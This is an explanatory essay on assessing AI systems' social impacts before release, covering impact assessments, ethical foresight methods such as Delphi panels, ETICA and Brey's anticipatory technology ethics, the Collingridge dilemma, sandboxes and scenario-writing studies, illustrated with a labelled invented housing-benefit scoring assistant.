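# Assessing the impact of AI systems before release: ethical foresight, impact assessments and sandbox testing

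## What is assessed before release, and why it is difficult

Pre-deployment impact assessment is any structured attempt, made before an AI system is released, to identify and judge the effects it will have on people and society. The developer, the organisation that buys the system or a regulator may carry it out. ISO (2025), the international standards body, published guidance on the practice as ISO/IEC 42005. The guidance covers the effects of a system and its foreseeable applications on individuals, groups and society.

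The Ada Lovelace Institute, a British research body that studies data and AI, found in *AI assurance?* (2023) that there is no single process for assessing the risks or impacts of AI systems and no common vocabulary for discussing them. But it also found that most methods share five components: identifying risks, ranking them, planning how to reduce them, monitoring them, and telling other people about them.

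### The housing-benefit assistant

Suppose that a city pays housing benefit, which helps tenants on low incomes with their rent. (The city, its AI system and their numbers are invented.) The city receives 20,000 applications a year and has enough staff to check 2,000 of them closely. A software company offers it an AI assistant that reads each application and gives the caseworker a score from 0 to 100 for how likely it is to contain an error, along with a recommendation to check it or let it through. The caseworker still decides. A check means writing to the applicant for payslips and a tenancy agreement, which delays the first payment by three weeks on average.

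Under EU law, the company is the provider, which develops the AI system and places it on the market, and the city is the deployer, which uses it. The applicants have neither role and may not know that the assistant exists, but most of its effects fall on them. It also affects people who never applied, such as an applicant's children or a landlord waiting for the rent, and it changes the caseworkers' jobs.

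### Impacts, scores, legal checks and audits

Before the sale, the company tries the assistant on a year of old applications whose errors the city has already found. The assistant picks out 2,000, of which 1,200 contain an error. This 60 per cent hit rate is a capability score, which measures how well the assistant performs a task. The impact is what happens to people. In a year like that one, 800 households with nothing wrong in their applications would wait three extra weeks for money the city owed them. The delay would annoy a household with savings, but one already behind with the rent could lose its home. The hit rate doesn't show which sort of household would be delayed. A rival product with the same hit rate might spread the delays evenly across the city or concentrate them on people with irregular earnings.

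*Open Veins of Algorithmic Auditing* (2026), which draws on ten years of community-led audits, makes the same point about the whole field: "a system is not yet an impact". On this view, the most informative measure of a deployed system is what happened to the people it scored, flagged or advised, but hardly anyone collects that information. Official registers can also miss a whole population, and a model built on them then misses it too. In the invented city, tenants who never applied because they could not read the form are missing from the old applications, so no test on those applications can show how the assistant would treat them.

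An assessor lacks this evidence about outcomes before release because the system has not yet flagged anyone. The methods described below are substitutes for it.

Floridi and Strait (2020), in *Ethical Foresight Analysis*, point out that a legal compliance check compares a technology with the wording of existing law, whereas an ethical evaluation must specify the harms and how they may change over time. The two can reach different conclusions. A three-week delay may be lawful even if it causes someone to lose their home, and a missing log entry may break a rule without hurting anybody.

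"Audit" has the least settled meaning of these terms. *Impact Matters!* (2026) adopts a broad definition, in which an audit is any independent assessment of a target against stated expectations, with accountability as its aim. Such an audit can take place before, during or after deployment. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Examining the Black Box* (2020) tried to clarify the terms by dividing audits into bias audits and regulatory inspections, and impact assessments into two kinds according to timing. As *The State of AI Ethics Report (Volume 4)* (2021) summarises the scheme, an algorithmic risk assessment looks for potential harms before launch, and an algorithmic impact evaluation studies the effects on people afterwards. Usage has not fully followed this scheme. "Algorithmic impact assessment" is also the usual name for a questionnaire about an automated decision system, which officials typically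 complete before they switch the system on. Whatever the label, evaluators working before release have to estimate harms, such as evictions, that they could count afterwards.

### Three questions, and where the methods came from

The methods fall into three families, and the easiest way to tell them apart is by the question each one answers.

Floridi and Strait use the term "ethical foresight" for the various ways of anticipating the ethical issues that a new technology, product or service may raise. Much of this work consists of writing scenarios, which are concrete accounts of how people might use a system and what might follow. Scenarios are used to find harms, and their writers need not believe that they will come true. Brey (2017), in *Ethics of Emerging Technology*, says that foresight analysts mostly no longer claim to predict the future. They describe possible futures and plausible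 ones, whose likelihood is more than negligible. For the city, one scenario might follow a cleaner with three employers whom the assistant flags every year because her monthly income never matches her form.

In an impact assessment, the assessors list the people affected, rank the effects, and assign a safeguard and a responsible person to each serious one. In the city, they might rank rent arrears first and make the head of the benefits office responsible for paying part of the money while a check is open. Floridi and Strait note that such checklists compare a product with standards already agreed and need not forecast anything. This is a strength when the harms are familiar, but it also means the assessment can miss a harm that nobody thought to list.

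Sandbox testing examines what happens when someone tries the system. Its reasoning resembles what Brey calls the experimental approach, whose supporters hold that some consequences emerge only as technology and society change each other, so foresight cannot reveal them. They ask whether it is acceptable to experiment with a technology in society, rather than whether the technology itself is acceptable. Ibo van de Poel, whose version Brey describes, sets thirteen conditions for a responsible experiment. For example, experimenters must contain hazards as far as they reasonably can, inform the people involved, and exclude or protect vulnerable subjects. Van de Poel is concerned with the gradual introduction of a technology into society, while a sandbox applies similar caution earlier and on a smaller scale.

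The word "sandbox" has two very different meanings. A technical sandbox is an isolated computing environment in which engineers run a system with limited access to the outside world. The city's engineers might run the assistant on copied applications, with no connection to the payment system. A regulatory sandbox is a supervised, time-limited programme in which a firm develops or tests a product under terms agreed with an authority. The protection comes from the supervision and legal terms, and the product may well be handling real applicants' cases. A firm can use either kind of sandbox without the other.

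These methods have a long history. Governments and businesses have used foresight analysis since the 1950s. Technology assessment, which studies a technology's wider consequences to inform policy, took shape in the United States in the 1960s around subjects such as supersonic transport and pollution. Environmental impact assessment made a formal study part of approving large projects, and privacy impact assessment later did something similar for the handling of personal data. *Putting AI Ethics to Work* compares today's AI ethics tools with such earlier uses of impact assessment and audit. Regulatory sandboxes came from finance, where Britain's Financial Conduct Authority opened one to firms in 2016. The older methods have a mixed record. *Social Control of Technological Risks*, a law article mainly about environmental and safety hazards, judges that technology assessment and environmental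 impact assessment have rarely achieved their original aim of informing collective decisions in advance, and have instead turned to easier questions or become preoccupied with procedure.

### The Collingridge dilemma

The classic explanation for that disappointment comes from David Collingridge, a British scholar of technology policy, in his 1980 book *The Social Control of Technology*. He argued that to avoid a technology's harms, people must know what the harms are or will be, and must be able to change the technology to avoid them. These two conditions seldom hold at the same time. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but people know too little about its social consequences to justify changing it. By the time the consequences are plain, "control has become costly and slow" (quoted in Genus and Stirling, *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*).

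*Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology* (Croy, 1996) recounts Collingridge's own example, the car. In 1908 engineers could easily have altered its design, but nobody could have foreseen the air pollution or the trouble with leaded petrol. Decades later anyone could see the damage, but change had become very hard. This was partly because technologies come to depend on one another, so altering one means altering many. *Social Control of Technological Risks* adds that change is also hard for political reasons, because a widely used technology creates groups with an interest in keeping it.

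The city would face the same problem on a smaller scale. Before it signs the contract, it can ask the company to drop a data field or show the caseworker a reason with each score. Three years later, it finally has good figures on rent arrears, but by then it has redesigned its forms around the assistant, and the caseworkers who knew how to pick out doubtful applications by hand have retired.

Several recent works on AI policy begin from this dilemma. *Governing rapid technological change* (2025) suggests that it is perhaps most apparent in AI, where the risks are hard to forecast until developers deploy systems at scale. *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (2026) cites scholars who observe that many risks of generative AI became apparent only after wide deployment.

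*If Innovation in AI Systematically Violates Fundamental Rights* (2025) notes that Collingridge did not take his dilemma literally, which would have made assessment before release pointless. His remedy was to give up on prediction and favour decisions that are easy to correct, meaning that people can discover a mistake quickly and undo it cheaply. Croy thinks this concedes too much. Being able to correct mistakes costs money, and nobody can say how much of that ability is worth buying without some idea of how bad the mistakes will be, so the remedy needs the foresight that Collingridge had declared impossible. Croy argues instead that prediction comes in degrees. In 1990 nobody could foresee everything about the electric car, but people could forecast its consequences far better than anyone in 1908 could have done for the petrol car.

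The history of risk regulation mostly supports Croy. According to *Social Control of Technological Risks*, societies have done well with new technologies that cause harm through familiar mechanisms, since even a disruptive invention burns known fuels and emits known pollutants. They have struggled where the harm depends heavily on how people respond to the technology, and where its capabilities are diffuse and poorly defined. The housing-benefit assistant falls partly into each group. Benefit offices already know what a late payment does to a poor tenant, and an assessor can use that knowledge before caseworkers see any scores. It is much harder to predict how caseworkers will behave after a year of seeing them. A general-purpose chatbot is harder to assess on both counts, because people may use it for almost anything. Brey considers foresight more reliable over one to five years than over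 thirty, and more reliable when analysts know which specific products are on the way.

### How users settle what a technology is for

People's responses are hard to foresee partly because designers do not decide alone what their inventions are for. Pinch and Bijker (1984), in *The Social Construction of Facts and Artefacts*, showed this with the bicycle. Young men "of means and nerve" rode the early high-wheeled bicycle, mainly for sport, while convention limited women to tricycles. The low-wheeled "safety bicycle", the ancestor of the modern bicycle, took nineteen years to settle into its form, from 1879 to 1898, as groups with different needs favoured different designs.

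Dunlop championed the air tyre as a cure for vibration. Sporting cyclists did not think vibration was a problem, most engineers considered the tyre a monstrosity, and the public laughed at it. Then it appeared on a racing bicycle and outpaced every rival, and both the sportsmen and the public accepted it as a way of going fast. Pinch and Bijker note that a race is a kind of test and that the race track may not match everyday road conditions, a point that also matters for testing AI systems.

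The telephone is the starker case. Fischer (1990) found in a study of telephone advertising that its American promoters saw it as a descendant of the telegraph and assumed that people would use it in the same way. They sold it chiefly to businesses. In 1909 a telephone company manager surveyed his customers' calls and disapprovingly classed 30 per cent of them as "idle gossip", at an average of seven and a half minutes each, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Texting Isn’t the First New Technology Thought to Impair Social Skills* (2016). On WNYC Studios' *Smooth Operator*, Fischer said that the companies discouraged chatter for about half a century and began to change their minds in the 1920s, when AT&T saw that it could make money from it. One Californian firm was already recommending its telephone as company for lonely farmers' wives by 1911. An assessor in the 1880s who asked the manufacturers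 what the telephone was for would have heard a good deal about doctors and drugstores, but nothing about the social conversation that became its main use.

Assessors distinguish between intended uses, unintended uses and side effects. Floridi and Strait, following Brey, illustrate the distinction with powerful video-editing software. Film professionals are the intended users. If a terrorist group uses the software to make polished propaganda, that is an unintended use. A side effect, which they call collateral, arises if the software becomes the industry standard and is so expensive and hard to master that film-makers without money can no longer get started. This harm follows from enough people using the software as intended.

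The city's intended use is to help caseworkers choose which applications to check. An unintended use would be the fraud department using the scores to investigate everyone above 90, although the company built the score to find errors, most of them innocent. The side effects might include caseworkers who stop reading the applications that the assistant lets through, or tenants who hear that "the computer" holds up claims like theirs and decide not to apply. The company's test on old applications covers only the intended use. The city can forbid the fraud department to see the scores, but it cannot make discouraged tenants apply, and next year's figures will not include them.

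## Ethical foresight analysis: the main methods step by step

The city can take account of tenants whom the assistant would discourage from applying only if somebody thinks of them before it buys the product. Ethical foresight methods are meant to make this depend less on luck. In early 2018, Floridi and Strait searched the literature for the methods that scholars cited most often and compared six, ranging from polls of experts to fictional histories of a moral debate.

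### Delphi panels and prediction markets

The Delphi method turns the opinions of an expert panel into one forecast. A facilitator recruits people who know different sides of the subject and sends them a questionnaire. They answer anonymously and may not confer, so nobody gives way to the most senior or forceful panellist. The facilitator then circulates a summary of the forecasts and the reasons for them, and the panellists can revise their answers. As Brey describes it, there are two or more rounds, and the mean or median of the last round is the result. When the question is open-ended, the facilitator instead narrows down a list of likely outcomes and ethical issues.

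Suppose the city asks twelve people how many households the assistant's delays would put into rent arrears in its first year. (These numbers are also invented.) The first answers range from 10 to 300. A debt adviser explains that landlords in the city add a late fee after two weeks, and several panellists who hadn't known this raise their estimates. After the third round the median is 90, which is useful to whoever has to budget for emergency payments. But people who read only the median won't know if the adviser, who meets these tenants every week, still estimates 250.

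A prediction market also produces a single number, but does so through trading. Participants buy and sell contracts that pay out if a stated event happens, so a contract that pays £1 and trades at 30p implies a probability of about 30 per cent. Google and Microsoft have used such markets internally to forecast when products would launch. Floridi and Strait knew of no recorded case of anyone using one to forecast the ethical outcomes of a technology. They do say that health care uses markets to predict ethical issues, but the paper they cite is about forecasting infectious disease. The lack of recorded cases is not very surprising, because a market needs an event that somebody can later declare to have happened or not, such as "more than 100 evictions" rather than "unfair treatment of tenants".

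Both methods work badly when participants have different ideas of what the product does. If a landlord believes the assistant decides claims and an engineer knows it only recommends checks, they are forecasting different things, and an average of their answers means little. Floridi and Strait warn that such an exercise can turn into group-think. Showing a broad panel exactly how the product works could solve this, but companies have commercial reasons not to reveal those details before release.

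### Technology assessment

Technology assessment is broader than a poll or a market. Floridi and Strait distinguish four kinds, which differ mostly in who takes part and what they are expected to produce. In a classical assessment, specialists would write a report for the city council on the assistant's dangers. In a participatory one, tenants, landlords and caseworkers would work out options together and present them to the council. An argumentative assessment has no fixed end, because public debate continues while the company refines the product. In a constructive assessment, tenants would meet with the engineers at the start of development. Supporters of this approach doubt that anyone can know objectively how a technology will affect society, so they try to shape the technology instead of giving a final verdict.

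Assessors draw on interviews, surveys, focus groups and scenarios. Some also build mathematical models of how measurable variables affect each other. Floridi and Strait think such models suit economic effects much better than ethical ones, because ethical considerations are very hard to express as continuous variables.

One recent variant, Designing by Debate, puts the participatory work in a set order. Organisers map the existing rules and solutions, look for people whose interests others have ignored, bring everyone together for intensive sessions with online follow-up, and then validate and combine the results. They can make the next project cheaper by reusing the contact list and the record of how earlier groups reached a solution.

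All this takes time and money and makes it hard to keep a product secret. Floridi and Strait conclude that technology assessment works well for government and industry-wide planning, but that within a company it is more useful for building ethical principles into a product than for discovering what issues the product will raise. Their judgment about companies may be too harsh in a case like the city's. A tenant who has waited for a late payment knows of consequences that engineers would be unlikely to guess, and she could describe them at the first meeting.

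### A continuing dialogue with developers

In 2006 Elin Palm and Sven Ove Hansson proposed ethical technology assessment, which replaces the single evaluation with a conversation that runs from early research until well after launch. The assessor repeatedly interviews or surveys the developers and takes them through a checklist of nine areas:

- privacy
- how information spreads and what people do with it
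- who gains power or control over whom
- how people meet and keep in touch
- justice, including questions of gender and minorities
- human reproduction
- sustainability
- relations between countries
- changes in what people value

The assessor compares accepted moral principles with what the developers expect to build and marks any conflicts. Palm and Hansson advise against relying on one ethical theory, so the developers may receive several alternative recommendations for the next version of the design.

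On this list, privacy and control raise many issues for the housing-benefit assistant, while human reproduction and international relations raise none. The list has no separate item for the most common harm, a late payment to somebody who urgently needs the money, so an assessor would have to identify it under justice.

Brey (2012), in *Anticipatory Ethics for Emerging Technologies*, complained that the list omits autonomy, human dignity, informed consent and distributive justice, though the last complaint is a little unfair because the list includes justice in some form. His stronger criticism is that Palm and Hansson do not specify what an assessor needs to learn from the developers, or how to use that knowledge in an ethical analysis. Floridi and Strait worry more about the choice of informants. Most of the information comes from developers, and although Palm and Hansson also want to hear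 from outsiders, they offer no practical way of reaching them. The assessment can therefore easily miss a concern that would be obvious to a tenant.

Federica Lucivero's modified version deals with part of this problem. She compares what developers, users, regulators and the media each expect of a technology, using sources such as marketing material and regulators' assessments of similar products. She also advises ethicists to be sceptical of scientists' and engineers' forecasts, since optimistic forecasts help them sell their ideas.

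### Scenarios in which morality changes

A forecaster can predict a technology correctly and still misjudge how people will feel about it. Boenink, Swierstra and Stemerding (2011) argued in *Anticipating the Interaction between Technology and Morality* that existing methods overlook this possibility because they treat morality as fixed. Most of these methods concentrate on "hard" impacts on health, safety and the environment, which analysts can measure. "Soft" impacts include changes in people's roles, responsibilities, norms and identities, which may in turn change the standards by which people judge the technology. For example, privacy may come to matter less in a society where personal information is everywhere.

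The housing-benefit assistant could have such an effect on the idea of responsibility without anyone deciding to change it. Today, a caseworker who lets a mistaken application through has misread a form. After ten years with the assistant, her managers might regard the same mistake as negligence if she ignored a high score, and might not blame her at all if she trusted a low one.

Changes of this kind happen on different scales. In Floridi and Strait's example, self-driving cars might first change how planners lay out particular towns and how people there regard someone who still drives a petrol car. They might then change insurance policies and accident law, and eventually the general idea of who is morally to blame for a death on the road. Forecasters predict small local changes better than changes in institutions or abstract principles, because local changes involve fewer unknowns.

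The techno-ethical scenarios method has three stages. The analyst first describes the technology and the "moral landscape" around it, meaning current beliefs, practices and rules, often with some history of how people settled earlier disputes.

The second stage uses a scheme called NEST-ethics, after "new and emerging science and technology". It is based on the observation that debates about new technologies tend to follow familiar patterns of argument and reply. The analyst lists what supporters promise, then the objections to those promises, and then the likely replies and counter-replies. In the city's case, supporters promise that caseworkers will find more errors with the same staff. A critic asks whether the assistant really finds more errors, and who has to wait while it does. The company replies that caseworkers have always delayed innocent people. The critic answers that a caseworker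 could at least say why. The company offers to display reasons, and the critic asks whether those are the real ones.

In the last stage, the analyst judges which resolution is most plausible and writes the scenario around it. Boenink and her co-authors did this for medical experiments on humans, in a scenario set in the Netherlands between 2010 and 2030.

The method is good at showing how an argument might run. Brey objects that people don't always argue about the issues they ought to. Some serious issues never cause public controversy because the technology is too opaque for outsiders to notice them, and some controversies rest on a misunderstanding. In the city's case, the press might well argue about robots judging the poor while the extra checks on people with several employers go unnoticed. Floridi and Strait add that an analyst who relies on past controversies will tend to miss new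 issues, especially those affecting groups that earlier writers ignored.

The same objection limits what anyone can conclude from moral change. Even if people no longer mind something by 2040, that doesn't make it acceptable. Today's worry may have been mistaken, or people may have got used to being treated badly, and we can't tell which from the scenario.

### ETICA and the literature as evidence

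ETICA was an EU-funded project on emerging information and communication technologies. Its *Final Report Summary* counts a technology as emerging if it is likely to become socially and economically relevant within 10 to 15 years. The project selected eleven such technologies, including robotics, virtual reality and ambient intelligence (surroundings full of unobtrusive sensors and computers).

The researchers lacked the resources to do much futures research of their own, so they took ethical issues from government documents, scientific papers and companies' published visions. They also used bibliometric analysis, a statistical study of publications, to find which technologies and ethical concepts often appeared together. From this they projected possible products and uses, and entered the issues in a table they called a normative issues matrix. The entry for robots, for instance, might include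 companionship and soldiering as uses, and privacy as a problem with any robot that has sensors. The team then evaluated the issues from the standpoints of law, gender, institutional ethics and technology assessment, ranked them, and made recommendations to policymakers.

The ETICA researchers assumed that biases in individual sources would tend to cancel out. Brey doubted this, and his doubt seems justified. Much of the material came from authors who had used no forecasting method, and if they had all read the same predictions, adding more sources would not help. He would have preferred the team to examine how each prediction was made before relying on it, though he grants that they did some checking. He also found that the team wrote mostly about general features of a technology and described few specific products in detail. Floridi and Strait make a related complaint about the results.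 One recommendation, that policymakers should realise that ethical issues depend on context and need the attention of people with local knowledge, gives a city official little to act on.

### Brey's three levels, applied to the housing-benefit assistant

Brey based his method, anticipatory technology ethics, partly on elements he approved of in the other methods. The analyst examines the technology, the artefact and the application separately, then compares the findings with a list of ethical values.

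The technology here is the statistical scoring of people from past records. Brey thinks engineers are the best informants at this level, because the questions are about the techniques themselves, regardless of what anyone builds with them. An engineer could explain that the model learns from the errors officials found, which depend on where they looked. If the city used to check people with several employers more strictly, its records will contain more of their errors, and this will affect any product trained on those records.

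The artefact is the assistant itself, regardless of who buys it. It scores each benefits application without giving reasons, so a caseworker in any benefits office would find it hard to challenge a score such as 87. It also processes payslips and tenancy agreements, which somebody could steal.

Brey uses "application" to mean a particular way of using or configuring the product. The analyst explores an application by specifying details of its context. For example, the caseworker may have twenty years' experience or be a temporary worker with forty files to clear by Friday, and the tenant may have savings or owe last month's rent. The same software causes different harm in each combination. Brey also includes the interests of people who never use the product, such as the landlord and the applicant's children.

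Engineers know less about artefacts and applications that do not exist yet, so for these Brey wants the analyst to read existing forecasts and bring together experts, including historians, sociologists of technology and marketers. Science fiction can also supply ideas, provided someone checks whether they are feasible.

The ethical work starts with identification. Brey's checklist is much longer than Palm and Hansson's and has four headings: harms and risks, rights, distributive justice, and well-being and the common good. For each item used, the analyst must say what would count in practice as respecting or violating it, because an item like "fairness" is otherwise easy to tick. Equal treatment, for example, could mean that having three employers doesn't make an applicant with a correct form more likely to wait three weeks. With a definition this precise, the city has something specific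 to demand from the company.

The analyst then evaluates how serious each issue is, how likely it is to arise, and what it conflicts with. For example, extra checks delay payments, but an uncaught error in March may become an overpayment that the tenant has to return in November. In optional later stages, the analyst can feed the results into the design, assign responsibilities or advise policymakers.

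Of the methods in this family, Brey's is probably the most useful to a city, because it turns a vague worry into something someone can check. Its results still depend on how good the analyst's checklist and informants are. Brey admits that every checklist is incomplete and recommends adding issues from the ethics literature, stakeholders and the analyst's own moral intuitions.

Floridi and Strait also report difficulties that Katie Shilton found when design teams tried the method. Engineers working on infrastructure, rather than on something people use directly, struggled to picture the social setting of their work and could easily argue that the problem was someone else's responsibility. Teams also usually needed a working prototype before they could begin, and by then they had already built some of their values into it, so they faced the Collingridge dilemma within a single project.

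### One forecast or several futures

Floridi and Strait separate methods that reduce the future to one forecast or set of guidelines from methods that generate several possible futures. Delphi and prediction markets belong to the first group, and Brey's method belongs to the second. The other methods are harder to place. In techno-ethical scenarios, the analyst considers alternatives but finally selects one ending. In ETICA, as Brey describes it, the analysts consider several futures and choose the most desirable or important.

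A single forecast has the advantage of being easy to test. If the Delphi panel predicts that 90 households will fall into arrears and 400 do, the panel was wrong, and the city can look for the reason. A set of five plausible futures is much harder to test, because one of them will usually resemble what happened and none of them is a prediction. But the set can show which conditions lead to which harm. For example, arrears might stay low as long as the office clears its checks on time, and rise steeply once a backlog forms. That is probably the most useful thing for the city to know, and the panel's median of 90 doesn't show it.

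Floridi and Strait think the choice should depend on what the organisation wants the analysis for. The city needs a number to set aside money, and alternative scenarios to decide what to watch after launch. It can get both from one panel by following a proposal by Petri Tapio, which Floridi and Strait mention, to build several scenarios from the themes in Delphi answers.

### What an organisation still has to decide

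An analyst using any of these methods must still choose an ethical theory. A utilitarian, who judges actions by their total consequences, would weigh the needless delays to 800 households against the benefit of finding 1,200 errors. Someone who starts from individual rights might object to making any tenant wait because she resembles people who made mistakes. The two analysts could agree on every forecast and still give the city opposite advice. Floridi and Strait recommend applying several theories, which will reveal the disagreement but not resolve it.

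They also found that, with a few exceptions, the methods don't specify who in a company should do the work or where in the organisation the review belongs. Those choices determine whether anyone acts on the results. A foresight team that reports to the sales department might write the same report as one that can stop a launch, but its report is more likely to be ignored.

Most of the methods also fail to account for who made a product. When Facebook launched a dating service, the ethical issues included how the service would use data from the company's other products. A small dating company would not have had that data. Similarly, the housing-benefit assistant raises different questions if its maker also sells credit scores to landlords.

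Secrecy and time pressure are the biggest obstacles to these methods. Most depend on interviews, panels or meetings, but firms want to launch quickly without revealing their plans. Floridi and Strait, whose research was partly funded by a Facebook grant, doubt that any effective process can fully overcome this. They suggest that companies could supplement the interviews with simulated users. They also suggest that foresight needs strong support from executives and should continue as the product changes. A public buyer like the city has more leverage than an ethicist on the company's staff, who can only ask for more time. The city can refuse to sign until the company has answered the tenants' questions.

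### The dispute over speculative ethics

The philosopher and historian of science Nordmann (2007), in *If and Then*, accused many ethicists of foreseeing too much, the opposite of the complaint discussed so far. Writing about nanotechnology and human "enhancement", he described a recurring trick. A sentence opens with "if" and a remote technical possibility, then ends with "then" and a duty that supposedly requires attention now, by which point people have forgotten the "if".

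Nordmann's clearest example concerns ageing. If scientists could extend life indefinitely, withholding the treatment might be comparable to letting people die. He accepts that as a legitimate hypothetical, but it then turns into the claim that anyone who questions the research today is complicit in those deaths, however unlikely the research is to succeed.

Another example comes from the draft minutes of a workshop on connecting brains to computers. Paralysed patients could transmit about 40 bits, or five letters, a minute, up from 2 bits a minute in 2002. According to the minutes, communication might approach the speed of natural speech by 2020 if progress continued at a similar rate. The minutes included no judgement on whether it would.

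Nordmann had three objections. First, treating a bare possibility as foresight misleads people about what is likely. Second, ethical attention is scarce, and giving it to immortality takes it away from technologies already in use, such as electrodes that alter patients' moods. Third, he thought questions about radically improved humans make no sense, because nobody is in a position to say what a better human being as a whole would be. He wanted ethicists to treat a technological promise as a claim on the present, and to ask how credible it is and whether it solves a problem that people acknowledge.

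Some ethicists replied that attention should be rationed by how much is at stake rather than by likelihood, since ordinary cost-benefit reasoning can justify preparing for an improbable event if it would be bad enough. If ethicists waited until a technology was nearly certain, scientists would have no ethical guidance while they could still change course. This is a convincing answer to the argument from scarcity. People insure their houses against fire without expecting one. The reply is less effective against Nordmann's main charge, because weighing costs and benefits requires at least a rough probability, which is lost when the "if" disappears. Ethicists may therefore discuss a remote disaster, provided they keep making clear that it is unlikely.

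One of Nordmann's examples shows how hard it is to judge that. In 2006 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that any picture of 2050 without human-level artificial intelligence made a big assumption, so people should consider the alternative. Nordmann objected that being unable to rule something out is not a good enough reason to take it seriously. He was right about the reasoning, which would equally support preparing for almost anything. But in 2026 few people would call human-level AI a distraction from real technology, and work that looked like speculation in 2007 has turned out to be early preparation.

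Grunwald, a German philosopher who works on technology assessment, takes a position between the two. He accepts that speculation has a place in thinking about future technologies, as long as those who speculate make clear what kind of knowledge they are relying on. He calls such reflection explorative philosophy, not applied ethics. In his view, it helps people understand what their visions of the future mean and what those visions assume about human beings.

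This accepts much of Nordmann's view, since he did not object to far-fetched scenarios as a way for people to reflect on themselves. It is sound as a rule about honesty, and it would have stopped the argument about ageing. The boundary between exploration and practical advice is harder to defend, because a scenario can move from one to the other as the technology gets closer, even if its text stays the same. It is therefore useful to attach a statement of the evidence to each scenario and to revise that statement.

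This dispute mostly does not apply to the housing-benefit assistant, because the product exists and the city already knows how late payments affect tenants. But a committee could still make a small version of the mistake Nordmann criticises. It might spend its meetings on whether AI should one day decide every welfare claim, and never discuss how tenants will pay the rent during a check.

### Use outside universities, and the missing test

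Large public projects have taken up some of these methods. *Ethical and social impacts-driven horizon scanning of new and emerging technologies* (Porcari, Buceti and colleagues, 2022) describes the horizon scanning done for TechEthos, an EU-funded project. Horizon scanning means reviewing a wide range of sources for trends and early signs of change. TechEthos had ten scientific partners and six science engagement organisations, far more help than a city or a small software company can expect.

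Government departments seem to have fewer methods to choose from. *Developing an ethical lens for horizon scanning and foresight* (Stone and McCully, 2024), written on behalf of the Nuffield Council on Bioethics, a British advisory body, states that very few available methods allow a systematic search for ethical issues, and that often only academics had used them. Stone and McCully planned to interview foresight teams across the British government and then draft a version that would need no extra staff or money. That would be difficult, because much of the value in these methods comes from talking to many people for a long time. Researchers and companies have also produced scenario exercises and software specifically for AI products.

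It is much less clear whether any of these methods produces accurate foresight. Brey wrote in 2017 that traditional forecasting had had only limited success and that nobody had yet thoroughly tested the newer methods. ETICA would be a good first case to test, because its reports date from around 2010 and its horizon of 10 to 15 years has now passed. The issues its researchers drew from the literature included privacy, autonomy, data protection and digital divides. All of these have mattered since, but people were already worried about them in 2010, so a fair test would have to do more than count the issues that came up. It would check which problems the researchers named that were not yet obvious, which serious ones they missed, and whether their ranking put the worst near the top.

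The city can make its own forecast easier to test by writing down the panel's figure of 90 households, the date and the panellists' reasons. A year later, somebody can count the arrears and see which reasons proved correct. The city would have to ask the advice centres about tenants who were put off applying.

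## Writing scenarios and using software to anticipate harms

The foresight methods described so far draw mostly on experts, who may lack the experience of people affected by an AI system, such as waiting for a benefit payment. Researchers have tried to widen the search for harms in two ways. Some ask large numbers of ordinary people to write short stories about a product. Others build software that uses language models or records of past failures to suggest possible harms.

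Scenarios have become much more common in computer science. Barnett, Kieslich and colleagues (2025), in *Scenarios in Computing Research*, reviewed 59 papers that used scenarios to explore the future of a technology. About two such papers a year appeared up to 2020, and 15 appeared in 2024. Ten papers used scenarios mainly to anticipate threats, while 22 used them to learn what people need and value. One team, for example, asked tenants in social housing about the security of smart-home devices.

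### How a scenario exercise works

The organisers first choose a use, a place and a date. Stories about "AI in welfare" could cover almost anything, so the city would ask for stories about this assistant in this benefits office two years after launch. The organisers then recruit people with different stakes in the product, such as tenants, caseworkers, landlords and engineers. Each person writes a short story in which characters act on their own motives and their actions have consequences. The organisers label every harm in the stories (researchers call this coding) and compare the harms each group raised. Finally, someone rewrites a story with a safeguard added to see whether the harm still happens.

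Kieslich, Diakopoulos and Helberger (2023), in *Anticipating Impacts*, followed most of these steps to study generative AI in the news. They recruited 156 EU residents online, divided equally among news consumers, technology developers and "content creators" such as journalists and copywriters. Each participant read a short description of what generative AI can and can't do, then wrote a story of about 300 words set five years ahead in their own society, with a main character from their own group. Participants received £11, plus £2 if their story was in the best tenth.

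The researchers dropped 20 off-topic stories and 17 that looked rushed or machine-written, which left 119. Two researchers separately coded the same 30 stories and agreed on a set of labels, and one then coded the rest. They identified 50 specific harms under ten themes, from job loss to polarisation.

Machine-written stories are a serious problem for this method because they replace the experience that the organisers are paying for. In a later study by the same team, a detection program flagged 16 writers. When the researchers contacted them, 14 of them withdrew without disputing the flag.

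### What different writers notice

The three groups worried about different things. News consumers wrote more about personal well-being, such as the distress of someone harassed with fake images, and about whether they could still trust the news. Content creators described the decline of journalism in the most detail, including advertisements that readers can't tell from reporting. Security came up rarely, and mostly among developers.

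Some of this difference arose because the instructions told each group to write about a character like themselves. The groups were also small, with 35 to 43 writers each, and 106 of the 119 writers were white. The study is therefore good evidence that a mixed group produces a wider list of harms, but only weak evidence of what developers or journalists in general believe.

In *My Future with My Chatbot* (Kieslich, Helberger and Diakopoulos, 2024), 106 people in the United States wrote stories about personal chatbots and were free to describe good or bad effects. Benefits to individuals appeared in 47 stories, benefits to society in only five, harms to individuals in 40 and harms to society in 26. Most of the writers worried about what would happen if the chatbot worked and everyone relied on it, for example that people would lose skills or jobs, rather than about malfunctions. Testing the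 product alone would not reveal these harms.

A few ideas, such as a threat to religion or a falling birth rate, each came from just one writer. Kieslich and colleagues treat these as leads. One story about religion doesn't establish a risk, but it gives an assessor a reason to talk to religious groups.

### A scenario for the housing-benefit assistant

Suppose that the city runs such an exercise and one of the writers is a letting agent. (Her story is invented, like the city.)

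> Marta lets flats for their owners. In spring, three new tenants pay their first rent three weeks late, and all tell her the council is checking their claim. Marta has never heard of the assistant, but she notices that each of the three has more than one job. In June, a hospital porter who drives a delivery van at weekends asks to see a flat. He earns too much to claim housing benefit, but Marta doesn't ask about that. She tells him the flat has gone, and the next day she lets it to a man with a single payslip.

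An assessor using a checklist with an item on equal treatment could find that the assistant delays people with several employers more often, and would probably record the harm as a three-week wait for some applicants. The porter would not appear in the assessment, because he never applied and the assistant never scored him. He loses a home because a stranger has drawn a conclusion from other people's late rent. The story doesn't show how often this would happen, but the city can use it to question real letting agents before signing the contract.

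### Adding a safeguard and rewriting the story

The city can now use Marta's story to test safeguards. Having the assistant show caseworkers a reason for each score changes nothing for her, because the rent still arrives late. But if the city pays the rent provisionally while a check is open, she sees no pattern of late payments, and the porter gets to view the flat. A landlord might object that provisional payments also arrive late, and write a third version of the story.

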